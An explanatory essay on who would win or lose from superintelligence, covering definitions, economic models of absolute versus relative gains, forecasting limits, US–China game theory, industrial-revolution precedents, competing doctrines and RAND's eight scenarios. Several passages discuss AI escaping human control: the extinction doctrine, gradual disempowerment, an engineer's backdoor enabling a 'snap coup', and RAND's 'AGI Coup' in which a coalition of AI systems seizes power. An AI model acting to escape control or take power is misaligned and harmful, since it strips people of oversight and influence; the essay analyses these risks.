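# Who would gain and who would lose from superintelligence, and how likely the rival paths to it are

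## What does it mean to win, lose or benefit from superintelligence?

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would far outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 appeal against rushing to build it, many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. People who take that aim seriously disagree about who would gain. It could be the first firm to succeed, that firm's government, its shareholders, everyone who uses the product, or no human at all. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because it is easy to confuse winning the race with benefiting from its result.

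### The basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the ablest people in almost every area, from social skills to original work in science. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence would run on and whether it would have experiences. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They accomplish things that no individual can, and without the exclusion any large corporation might already qualify. But they are not intellects, and they do much worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a live conversation.

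Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can do, is a less demanding standard than superintelligence. Researchers disagree about where to set it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, chose the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, adapted the tests that psychologists use on people, and scored GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. Both scored zero on storing long-term memories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets a higher standard, performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human performance as the measure, on the ground that human cognition is not meaningfully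 general, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Meeting any of these standards would not show who gains. *A Definition of AGI* states that its score does not directly predict automation or the economic spread of AI.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It might last decades. An intelligence explosion is a very fast takeoff driven by AI that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good set out the reasoning for one in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *The Coming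 Technological Singularity* but thought Good had passed over the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would not be a tool of humans, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. His earlier paper, *What is a Singleton?* (2005), defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, but Bostrom's examples also include a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine. He allowed that the inhabitants might pursue quite different goals and elect the people who decide.

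A decisive strategic advantage need not produce a singleton, because it is a capability that its holder might decline to use. Countries could also, in principle, agree to form a singleton with nobody far ahead. Whether the first developer of superintelligence would gain the power to dominate is disputed.

In a multipolar outcome, several actors hold comparably powerful AI and none dominates. Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, describes the present world as multipolar but says it may not be stable. He thinks a multipolar world can turn into a singleton, but that a singleton, once established, is overwhelmingly likely to last. If he is right, counting who holds power shortly after takeoff could be misleading, since several holders might later become one.

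### Winners and beneficiaries

The winner is the actor that ends up with the most control or the largest share of resources. Beneficiaries are those who end up better off than they would have been without superintelligence, whether or not they control any of it, and losers are those who end up worse off. One actor could win while billions of people benefit, or while hardly anyone does.

The first mover, meaning the developer that reaches superintelligence first or the state behind it, is not guaranteed to win or benefit. It can lose everything, for example through confiscation. In a comment on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that an economically dominant firm seemed much likelier to have its assets seized by force than to start seizing the world's. A firm's wealth depends on a state that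 enforces its property rights, and that state has an army. Christiano made an exception for very rapid jumps in capability, especially ones that took the world by surprise, so his point is strongest when takeoff is slow enough for governments to notice.

Competition could also hurt a company that builds superintelligence. The company might earn only an ordinary return, or go bankrupt paying for the computers. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* draws on an old economic argument that a firm without some degree of monopoly cannot capture the full value of the ideas it originates, because ideas are easy to copy. The firm may still profit from a short head start, or from owning something that the idea makes more valuable. For example, a mining company that invents a better way to dig ore gains because its own deposits become more valuable, even if rivals copy the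 method. The rest of the value goes to rivals and customers.

States face a similar problem. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that a state that "wins" an AI race may not remain internally stable. If Good's proviso fails and the machine does not stay under control, whoever builds it first may also be the first to lose from it.

It also matters whether "the actor" means the people who build a technology or their country. Commenters in the same reading group argued over whether the United States could have dominated the world in the short period when it alone had atomic bombs. One doubted it, given what the Soviet Union had already survived in 1941 and 1942. KatjaGrace thought it plausible, but added that no small group inside the bomb project could easily have done the same.

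Bystanders can benefit greatly from superintelligence without winning anything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes medical advances that greatly extend healthy life and enough material abundance to give everyone a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy. Someone who owns no shares in an AI company and never uses its products could live years longer because a local hospital stocks a drug that a superintelligence designed.

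### Absolute and relative gains

Suppose a group holds 1% of an economy worth 100. Superintelligence then makes the economy twenty times larger, and the group's share falls to 0.2%. Its holdings grow from 1 to 4, so its members are four times richer, but their share of the economy is a fifth of what it was. Everyone else's combined holdings grow from 99 to 1,996.

A group's holding is its share multiplied by the size of the economy, so growth can make up for a very large fall in share, up to a point:

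| Group's share after the growth | What it holds | Against its original holding of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | twenty times richer |
| 0.2% | 4 | four times richer |
| 0.05% | 1 | unchanged |
| 0.02% | 0.4 | 60% poorer |

A group's break-even share of the economy is its old share divided by the growth factor, here 1% divided by 20, or 0.05%. But this compares the group with its own past, and benefiting means doing better than it would have done without superintelligence. If the economy would have doubled anyway, with the group keeping its 1%, the group would have had twice what it has today, so its break-even share rises to 0.1%. If it ended with 0.08%, it would have 1.6 times what it has today, making it richer, but it would still have lost from superintelligence. Its members might never find out, because nobody can observe the world without superintelligence.

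Whether people should care about how much they have or what share they have depends on what they want. For food, medicine and most manufactured goods, the absolute amount matters, and a group with 4 lives far better than it did with 1. The share matters for things that growth does not multiply, such as land. If people bid for a fixed supply of land in proportion to their wealth, the group in the example ends up with a fifth of the land it could once afford. Political influence and military security work in much the same way, so a government might regard a fourfold gain in income as a defeat. The group might also lose its 4, because the holders of the other 1,996 could take it and the group has less to bargain with than it used to.

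### Who could gain or lose

The developers of superintelligence are the obvious candidates to benefit, followed by the states that host, fund or regulate them. Owners of capital are a separate group, since people can own data centres, land or shares without developing anything. Amadori and colleagues report that even the forecasters who expect near-complete automation within a recognisable economy think people will remain in it as capital holders and consumers. That would favour people who own capital, but someone whose only asset is the ability to work would need another source of income.

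Workers displaced by superintelligence would have far fewer kinds of work to move into than those displaced by earlier automation, because superintelligence by definition outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work. The history of industrialisation, often cited to reassure workers, is therefore a poor guide to how they would fare. Bostrom recalls that early industrialisation put great burdens on large parts of the population and that, with new social policies and a long period of growth, it later brought large gains in health, nutrition and life expectancy. He drew that parallel for near- and medium-term AI, which he modelled as a continuation of earlier automation.

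Users gain whenever the product is worth more to them than it costs. Bostrom notes that free software can narrow differences in welfare, provided people have the hardware and skill to use it and it meets a need they have. These conditions matter a lot for countries without frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). Their citizens might get cheap medicine and tutoring from abroad, but on terms that a supplier could change and their governments had no say over.

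Future people make it harder to say who benefits, because their interests can conflict with those of people alive now. A pause in development, for example, could leave an eighty-year-old worse off but benefit her great-grandchildren. Almost 1% of the human population dies each year, as Bostrom points out, so if superintelligence would sharply cut the death rate, each year of delay would mean many preventable deaths. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who will ever live would still accept a modest delay if it lowered the risk that humanity has no future at all.

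The last possible winners or losers are the AI systems themselves. Things can go well or badly for them only if they have experiences. If they do, the stakes could be enormous, because software is cheap to copy. Bostrom describes how independent owners would have reason to keep adding digital workers until one more costs as much to run as it can earn by working as hard as possible. A country that passed laws to protect such workers might drive the business elsewhere. Under these conditions, digital minds could make up most of the losers.

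Most people belong to several of these groups. A nurse with a pension fund is a worker, a user and a small owner of capital, and she could lose in one role and gain in the others.

### Five unknowns

Who gains from superintelligence depends on five things nobody yet knows: whether anyone builds it, whether people can control it, whether one actor or several hold it, who owns or commands it, and whether the gains are shared. The competing accounts of how it would arrive differ largely in what they assume about these five things.

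Building superintelligence is a choice as well as a technical problem. More than 71,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. If such a ban held, nobody would win or lose from superintelligence, though people would still gain and lose from the weaker AI that remained legal.

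The rest of the list matters to humans only if they control the AI. The control problem, as Bostrom calls it, is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. If designers fail to solve it for a system powerful enough to overrule them, its owners will have a legal claim to it but no control over it. Spreading AI among many holders may not help much either. Bostrom remarks that competition among many modern humans did little for the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them.

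If control of superintelligence does hold, the dangers to everyone else depend on how many parties have it. A singleton could end arms races and settle disputes that independent powers cannot, but a whole civilisation would then depend on it. If a state ruins itself today, its people can leave and its neighbours can overtake it, whereas under a bad singleton there would be nowhere else to go. A multipolar world keeps those escape routes open, but its many independent actors are also a danger. If it became cheap to engineer a destructive microbe and very expensive to defend against one, then with enough such actors, somebody would eventually release it.

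We can know how many holders there are without knowing who they are. Shareholders may own a system that executives direct and a government can requisition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by the AI. Bostrom suggests that who holds power depends partly on what limits progress. If the main limit is processing power, influence will tend to follow existing wealth and political power, because money buys computers and governments can regulate them. If it is one last algorithmic insight, a small and unrepresentative group could gain the most influence.

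Who shares in the proceeds is a separate question from who is in command, since a dictator might distribute them generously and a democracy might keep them from foreigners. If the economy grew enough, even a small share of it could keep everyone outside the commanding group from becoming poorer. For example, if they held half of an economy of 100, they would need only 2.5% of an economy of 2,000 to have as much as before. Growth alone would not guarantee them that share. They would have to receive it through wages, cheaper goods, returns on things they own, or transfers that those in command agree to pay.

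## Why is it hard to say in advance who will gain?

Changing the answer to one of the five unknowns can turn a winner into a loser. For example, a shareholder in the leading AI company does very well if people can control the system and the company keeps its property, but loses everything if a government seizes the company.

### A chain of uncertain steps

Someone who is 80% sure of each of five independent answers has only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of being right on all five. This somewhat overstates the difficulty. The last three questions matter only if someone builds superintelligence and people can control it, so five yes-or-no questions give 32 combinations but only ten distinct cases. The answers also tend to be correlated, since whatever limits how many actors hold superintelligence also affects who they are.

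So the number of steps is a fairly weak reason for doubt. The bigger problem is that a single step can change who gains. Milanovic (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, expects capital's share of national income to rise, because production will use more capital per worker and he doubts that the profit rate will fall enough to cancel this out. With ownership as it is now, that makes the rich richer. But if every citizen held shares in the top AI companies and could not resell them, the same rise need not increase inequality.

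Today's AI already shows reversals like this on a small scale. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, compare two studies. In a call centre, AI tools raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for novices, with little effect on experienced staff. In a university debating competition, AI made the stronger debaters 12% more likely to win and did little for the weaker ones. Their explanation is that AI supplies prediction (how likely each outcome is) and leaves people to supply judgment (how much each outcome matters), so it narrows the gap between workers who differ mainly in how well they predict and widens it between those who differ in judgment.

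This could decide which countries gain. Call-centre wages in India might rise relative to American ones, while work that depends on judgment might concentrate in places like the US innovation hubs. But both studies involve people working with a limited assistant. A superintelligence might be better than both novices and experts at every part of their jobs, in which case neither pattern would be much help in predicting who gains.

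### Small leads that might grow

A lead of a few months could disappear or become permanent. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a model of two competing economies to find out what separates these cases. In the model, using AI widely generates experience that improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. Meanwhile imitation and market saturation wear the leader's advantages away. When hardware is plentiful and neither advantage can sustain itself alone, the lead keeps growing if

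β × ρ > λx × λz

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology drives wider use. The two λ terms are the rates at which leads in technology and in use would fade on their own.

Suppose both leads fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the right-hand side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.15, their product is 0.0225 and the follower catches up, but if both are 0.25, the product is 0.0625 and the leader pulls away. Nobody can measure β or ρ precisely enough to tell these cases apart for a technology that does not exist yet, and Sytsma says that these feedbacks have no empirical precedent.

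He therefore ran 4,000 simulations with numbers drawn from wide ranges. The two economies converged in roughly a fifth of them. In between 39% and 62%, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's after 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusted. Lengthening the head start from three months to two years mostly made the divergence more extreme and hardly changed how often it happened.

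Sytsma stresses that these percentages are not forecasts, and they depend heavily on the ranges he chose. The parameter that controls whether a technological lead reinforces itself was equally likely to take any value from −0.30 to 0.50. Any value above zero gives the leader something like an intelligence explosion, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed one from the start. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The model is therefore better evidence that a threshold could exist than that the world is likely to cross it.

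Amplification alone also does not make the winner unpredictable. In Sytsma's model the early leader stays ahead, so anyone who knew the size of the lead and the strength of the feedbacks could name the winner. Chaos is a more serious obstacle, because it limits prediction in a way that more intelligence cannot overcome. In *superintelligence is not omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson describe chaotic systems, in which uncertainty grows exponentially. Weather is the standard example, and detailed forecasts of it become useless after about ten days. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring today's conditions a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days of useful prediction.

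One commenter on the post objected that intelligence is mostly for steering. A good pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where she can control it, without predicting its whole path. This seems right for politics as well as for mechanical examples. A powerful actor that can keep correcting its course may get what it wants even in a chaotic world. Chaos is a better reason to doubt forecasts of who will become that powerful than to doubt what they could do with the power.

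### Predicting a mind abler than one's own

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. An editor, John Campbell, rejected an attempt, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that writers who tried to extrapolate technology came to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

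*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns this intuition into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy's proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction of a superintelligence's specific actions. He accepts that people could still do better than chance. A chess beginner, for example, can often guess that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, even though the beginner plays far worse, but cannot guess every move correctly.

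They might also predict the result without predicting the actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure what it will achieve. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not foresee its moves, because that would have required playing as well as it did, but they knew it would try to win.

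The entry *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those same chances. You are equally unsure of the next move against either player, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A strange move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, but if Deep Blue makes one, you have probably missed something.

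This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we can know nothing about a superintelligence's effects. But chess programs usually start with the same pieces as their opponents, and a better player can lose from a bad enough position. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) is the organisers' write-up of an event where a top engine played humans with some of its pieces missing. It estimates that, at classical time controls, the engine breaks even without one knight against players rated about 2600, which is strong grandmaster level. Without both knights it breaks even at about 2000, though that figure is partly a guess, since three of the five opponents at those odds were underrated juniors. A superintelligence with no money, robots or allies might be in a similar position at first.

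Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a chess novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but does know that it won't knock the board over. A superintelligence acting in the wider world would not be limited to a known set of moves, so it could take kinds of action that nobody has thought to worry about.

We know that Deep Blue is trying to win at chess. Even if we could predict that a superintelligence would get what it wants, we would know little about who would benefit unless we also knew what it wants and whom it obeys. If two superintelligences of similar strength worked for rival owners, we could not predict which side would win just from knowing that both were brilliant, as is also true when two chess champions play each other.

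In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom suggested that people could predict some of the outcome by listing the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, and expecting the world to settle into a state that fits one of them. He also thought that economic rationality would make competing agents partly predictable. The first method works only if people manage to give the system their values, and it still leaves open whose values those would be. Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, proposed using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Such predictions are firmer, but many very good and very bad futures are physically possible.

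### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast that one country will dominate the world could change what other countries do. A country expected to lose might race harder, sabotage the leader or offer it a deal, and any of these could make the forecast wrong.

Some evidence suggests that expectations matter in this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants discussed how the US government should respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes. Participants in an exercise do not have to live with the consequences of their advice, so this is modest evidence about what real officials would do. But *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026)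 also attributes an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

A government could plan all three reactions at once. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels with China about AGI. Chinese planners can read these recommendations and adjust their own plans.

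In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the US–China contest with game theory. In his simplest version, a Prisoner's Dilemma, both countries would grow faster if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. Suppose, for illustration, that each country gets 3 points if neither sabotages and 2 if both do, and that if only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each country then gets one more point by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and get 2 points instead of 3.

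Root later adds shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control, which could make cooperation possible. In the example, suppose that any sabotage exposes both countries to a disaster with an expected loss of 2 each. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival now gets 2, which is worse than the 3 it would get by cooperating. But if it expects the rival to sabotage, it gets 0 by sabotaging too and −1 by cooperating. Each country therefore does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, so either cooperation or sabotage would come about if both countries expected it.

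Forecasters can try to account for reactions to their forecasts, and obscure forecasts may provoke no reaction. But when two opposite predictions would each be self-fulfilling, a better model of the technology will not help forecasters choose between them. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither distinct nor observable, so governments might not even know when to react.

### What earlier technologies did

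Industrialisation is the obvious place to look for a precedent. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, compares British output per worker with real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the cost of living:

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Over the whole 120 years, output per worker grew about 2.8 times and real wages about 2.5 times, but for decades workers mostly didn't share in the gains, and many died before wages caught up. Between 1800 and 1830 real wages did not grow, while output per worker rose by about a fifth. Capital's share of national income rose from 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the middle of the nineteenth, and labour's fell from about 60% to around half.

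Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, about when the pause was ending. Ricardo, Malthus and Marx also expected wages to stay flat as capitalism developed. They described the economy they had seen reasonably well, but the forecast they based on it was wrong.

According to Allen, the new technology raised the demand for capital and so raised profits. Capitalists invested some of those profits, and once investment had caught up with what the technology required, wages began to rise with productivity. Other historians blame the pause in wage growth on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive. Gregory Clark estimates faster wage growth and slower output growth than Allen does, which would make workers the winners. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing, but historians still disagree about who gained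 from the industrial revolution, long after it happened.

Gains also differed between countries. Britain and the other early industrialisers pulled far ahead of China and India, so a British labourer could have stagnant wages in a country that was gaining. Technology was not the only difference between these countries. Allen notes that wages in eighteenth-century Britain and the Low Countries were already higher than anywhere else in Eurasia.

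The political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that great powers rose more by spreading general-purpose technologies widely than by inventing them first. An invention in one laboratory adds little to national income until thousands of firms have people who know how to use it. If AI follows this pattern, a country that is second to invent it could still gain the most.

That possibility matters because the United States and China have somewhat different priorities in AI. Panellists convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that US firms often emphasise frontier breakthroughs, while China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on using AI across existing industries. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that China is probably ahead in the contest that matters, citing more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Downloads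 show how widely the models have spread, but a downloaded model may add nothing to anyone's output.

CNAS argues that a government's possession of AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The government would have to find valuable tasks that the AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it would fail. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* makes a similar point about computing. A desktop computer now gives each user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because the slow parts of a job limit how fast the whole job gets done. This argument is strong for AGI at roughly human level but weaker for superintelligence, which might be better than any government at finding and removing the slow parts.

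Earlier technologies did not replace human thought and could not act on their own. Steam engines replaced muscle, but people still had to design, run and repair them. Wages in Allen's model eventually rose because more capital made each worker more productive. If AI can do the work alone, the extra capital can be more AI, and even heavy investment need not raise anyone's wage. Sytsma's model assumes that AI can do this, and payments for labour move from people to AI services as people's share of the work shrinks towards zero.

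In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the human capacity to check AI's work to stay scarce. People who can do that would be well placed to gain, at least until AI can check the work better than they can. Milanovic takes a gloomier precedent from a paper by Matthew Lowenstein: horses multiplied for as long as people found new uses for them, and their numbers collapsed once machines took over those uses. The comparison is limited because people, unlike horses, can own the machines and vote on what to do with the proceeds.

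Ding's pattern might not hold either. Past technologies spread slowly partly because people had to learn to use them. A superintelligence could do much of the installing and teaching itself, which would help countries that started late if its owner shared it with them. But an owner that could use it to run whole industries might prefer not to share it.

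## Which accounts of how superintelligence arrives compete, and who gains under each?

People who disagree about who would gain from superintelligence often disagree first about how it would arrive. Amadori and colleagues collected statements by researchers, executives and policy analysts, and sorted them into three doctrines. In the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over all others. In the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of it and either dies out or permanently loses power. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of the work people do, but states and markets survive.

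Amadori and colleagues campaign on AI risk. Two list addresses at ControlAI, a campaign group, and two at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and their paper ends with a call for urgent international coordination. They mostly quote people's own writing, so readers can check whether the paper represents it fairly. But they chose the categories, and their "replacement" category covers everyone from people who expect AI to help with parts of a job to people who expect nearly all jobs to disappear.

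### The three doctrines

In the dominance doctrine, a small lead grows because AI systems take over AI research, so the leader's systems improve faster than its rivals' do. The leader then turns its lead into military power, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, or huge drone swarms. The leader could force every other AI programme to stop, by threat or by attack. This assumes that the operators can keep the system under control.

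The clearest proponent is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that a lead of only months could be decisive. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has also written that a temporary lead could become durable.

The leading state wins in this account, and its allies might share the gains. Rival states lose most of their independence, but their people need not become poorer. Aschenbrenner imagines the United States offering China and others a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs if they agree not to build rival systems. Most citizens of the winning state could also lose, and might fare worse than people in the rival states. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups", in which whoever commands the system, perhaps an engineer who planted a backdoor in it, overrides the government.

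The extinction doctrine starts from nearly the same expectations. Its proponents, such as Yudkowsky, also think that superintelligence could come soon and that automated research would speed up progress. Both camps agree that people could not regain control of a superintelligence once they had lost it. They disagree about whether researchers will learn to control such a system before somebody builds one. If researchers don't learn in time, the first mover loses along with everyone else, including its shareholders and government.

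Most proponents of the replacement doctrine expect slower progress. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has said that AGI is many decades away, and Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, has said that language models cannot reach it. People who think AI will never far outperform humans expect nobody to gain or lose from superintelligence. But some proponents expect dramatic progress. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have each written essays in which AI does most jobs and speeds up science while governments and property rights continue.

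In this account, consumers gain through better medicine and cheaper goods, and owners of capital also gain. Proponents disagree about whether workers would. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that if existing goods became almost free, people would want new ones, and making those would create jobs. He has also speculated that venture capital might be the only occupation left. Altman and Amodei expect demand for human labour to disappear eventually.

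Citizens could lose political power as well as wages. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this "the intelligence curse", after the resource curse. In that theory, governments rich in oil neglect their people because they can raise money without an educated and productive population. A government that got its revenue from AI-run industries might have as little reason to pay for schools or respect civil liberties.

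Many experts hedge between the doctrines. Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei in support of all three. He wants democracies to stay ahead of China, thinks there is a substantial chance of catastrophe, and has described AI defeating most diseases within a political order we would recognise. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that it would be "hubris or insanity" to think the technology carries no risk, but he still called building it one of the best ways for humanity to advance.

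Someone can consistently believe that whoever controls superintelligence will dominate and also fear that nobody will control it, although the first belief is a reason to race and the second is a reason to stop. Proponents of the extinction doctrine often accept that states will race, and think this makes disaster more likely because competitors will cut corners on safety.

### Losing influence without a takeover

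*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a world in which AI improves steadily, no system seizes power, and humans still end up with no influence over what happens to them. Amadori and colleagues classify this scenario under the extinction doctrine, but it fits badly there.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because firms and states need them to work, pay taxes and fight. They think we overlook this dependence because we have never seen a society without it. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. If AI does the work, wages stop paying for that consumption. A state funded by taxes from AI companies also has less reason to care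 what its citizens want.

In this account, competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI. Suppose two firms use AI to manage their supply chains, but only one has a person approve every decision. If the AI's decisions are better and faster than the person's, the firm that requires approval loses customers until it drops the requirement or closes. Voters might try to protect human jobs, but AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Aligning individual AI systems is not enough to prevent this, because it could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

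The firms and states that delegate the most to AI gain at first because they beat their more cautious rivals, but they may lose those gains if AI systems end up making all the important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes for everyone else. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or a basic income, while AI systems direct more and more of the economy. Most people might then count as beneficiaries, though no human would be a winner. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, even if entertainment is almost free, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

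Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story includes only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that people notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and he thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. His social theory and historical analogies are good evidence that people would resist, but weaker evidence that they would succeed.

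Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist will eventually be displaced by those who do not. That is convincing for a single firm, but a large country could close its market to foreign competitors, and several countries could agree on limits. Timing may matter more, because in a simple model they present, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. If that is right, workers would have the least reason to resist while they still had the most power to do so.

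### Slow adoption and ordinary politics

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. According to a course page at Aalborg University, they expect its effects to unfold over decades and think existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI helps or harms people when someone deploys it, not when someone develops it, and that companies, regulators and users can intervene at many points in between. In slides of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, the products that companies build with it, and the later stages in which people adopt those products and adapt to them. For example, a language model is an invention and an AI code editor is a product, while getting millions of people to change how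 they work is a later stage that takes much longer.

In a conversation with the publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan supported this with figures that Altman had disclosed. Although OpenAI offered reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used them on a given day. This is decent evidence that people are slow to change their habits. It is weaker evidence about companies that replace a whole department with AI, because the department's staff don't have to learn to use it.

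Narayanan and Kapoor think people can decide how far AI replaces anyone, so their account does not fit neatly under replacement. It also does not name a winner. If adoption is slow, governments have time to tax, regulate and retrain workers, and who gains will depend on ordinary politics. A worker in a country with strong unions might benefit while someone with the same job elsewhere loses. As with the earlier technologies that Ding studied, inventing AI first would matter less than getting people to use it.

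A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't show AI is normal. That is a good objection, because a slow start is compatible with almost anything later. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely only on a slow start. They think the limits they describe would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many of those limits lie outside the systems, such as a hospital's rules on who may prescribe drugs.

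In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". People who expect an intelligence explosion are predicting such a discontinuity, so much of the disagreement is about whether one will happen.

### RAND's eight scenarios

The three doctrines contain little about who gains when several countries succeed, or when nobody does. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025, RAND report RRA3034-2) fills some of this gap. Pavel, Ke and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and transformative, and include superintelligence in some scenarios. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and arranged eight scenarios in a grid. One axis is centralisation, meaning how few actors develop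 and control the most capable AI, and the other is what happens to the power of the United States and its adversaries.

| Outcome | Several developers | One leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads: the US, its allies and their companies gain, while China and Russia fall behind | The New '90s: the US government and its partner companies gain, and decide who else may share the benefits |
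| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2: China gains by drawing level with the US | Authoritarian Advantage: the Chinese state gains, as do other authoritarian governments that use its surveillance technology |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier: companies, criminals and other non-state groups gain at the expense of states | The AGI Coup: a coalition of AI systems gains and people lose, including the developers |
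| Development halts | The Corked Bottle: nobody gains much, and both powers secretly cheat on a treaty | Mushroom Cloud Computing: nobody clearly gains, because China risks war rather than fall behind |

The scenarios make different assumptions about the technology as well as about politics. In the coalition of democracies, AI helps defenders as much as attackers, so the United States can let many companies and allies use it. In The New '90s, AI finds security holes much more easily than it fixes them, and the US government takes direct control of development. The Wild Frontier assumes that AGI is cheap, that thieves steal the leading models, or that their owners release them with open weights so anyone can run them.

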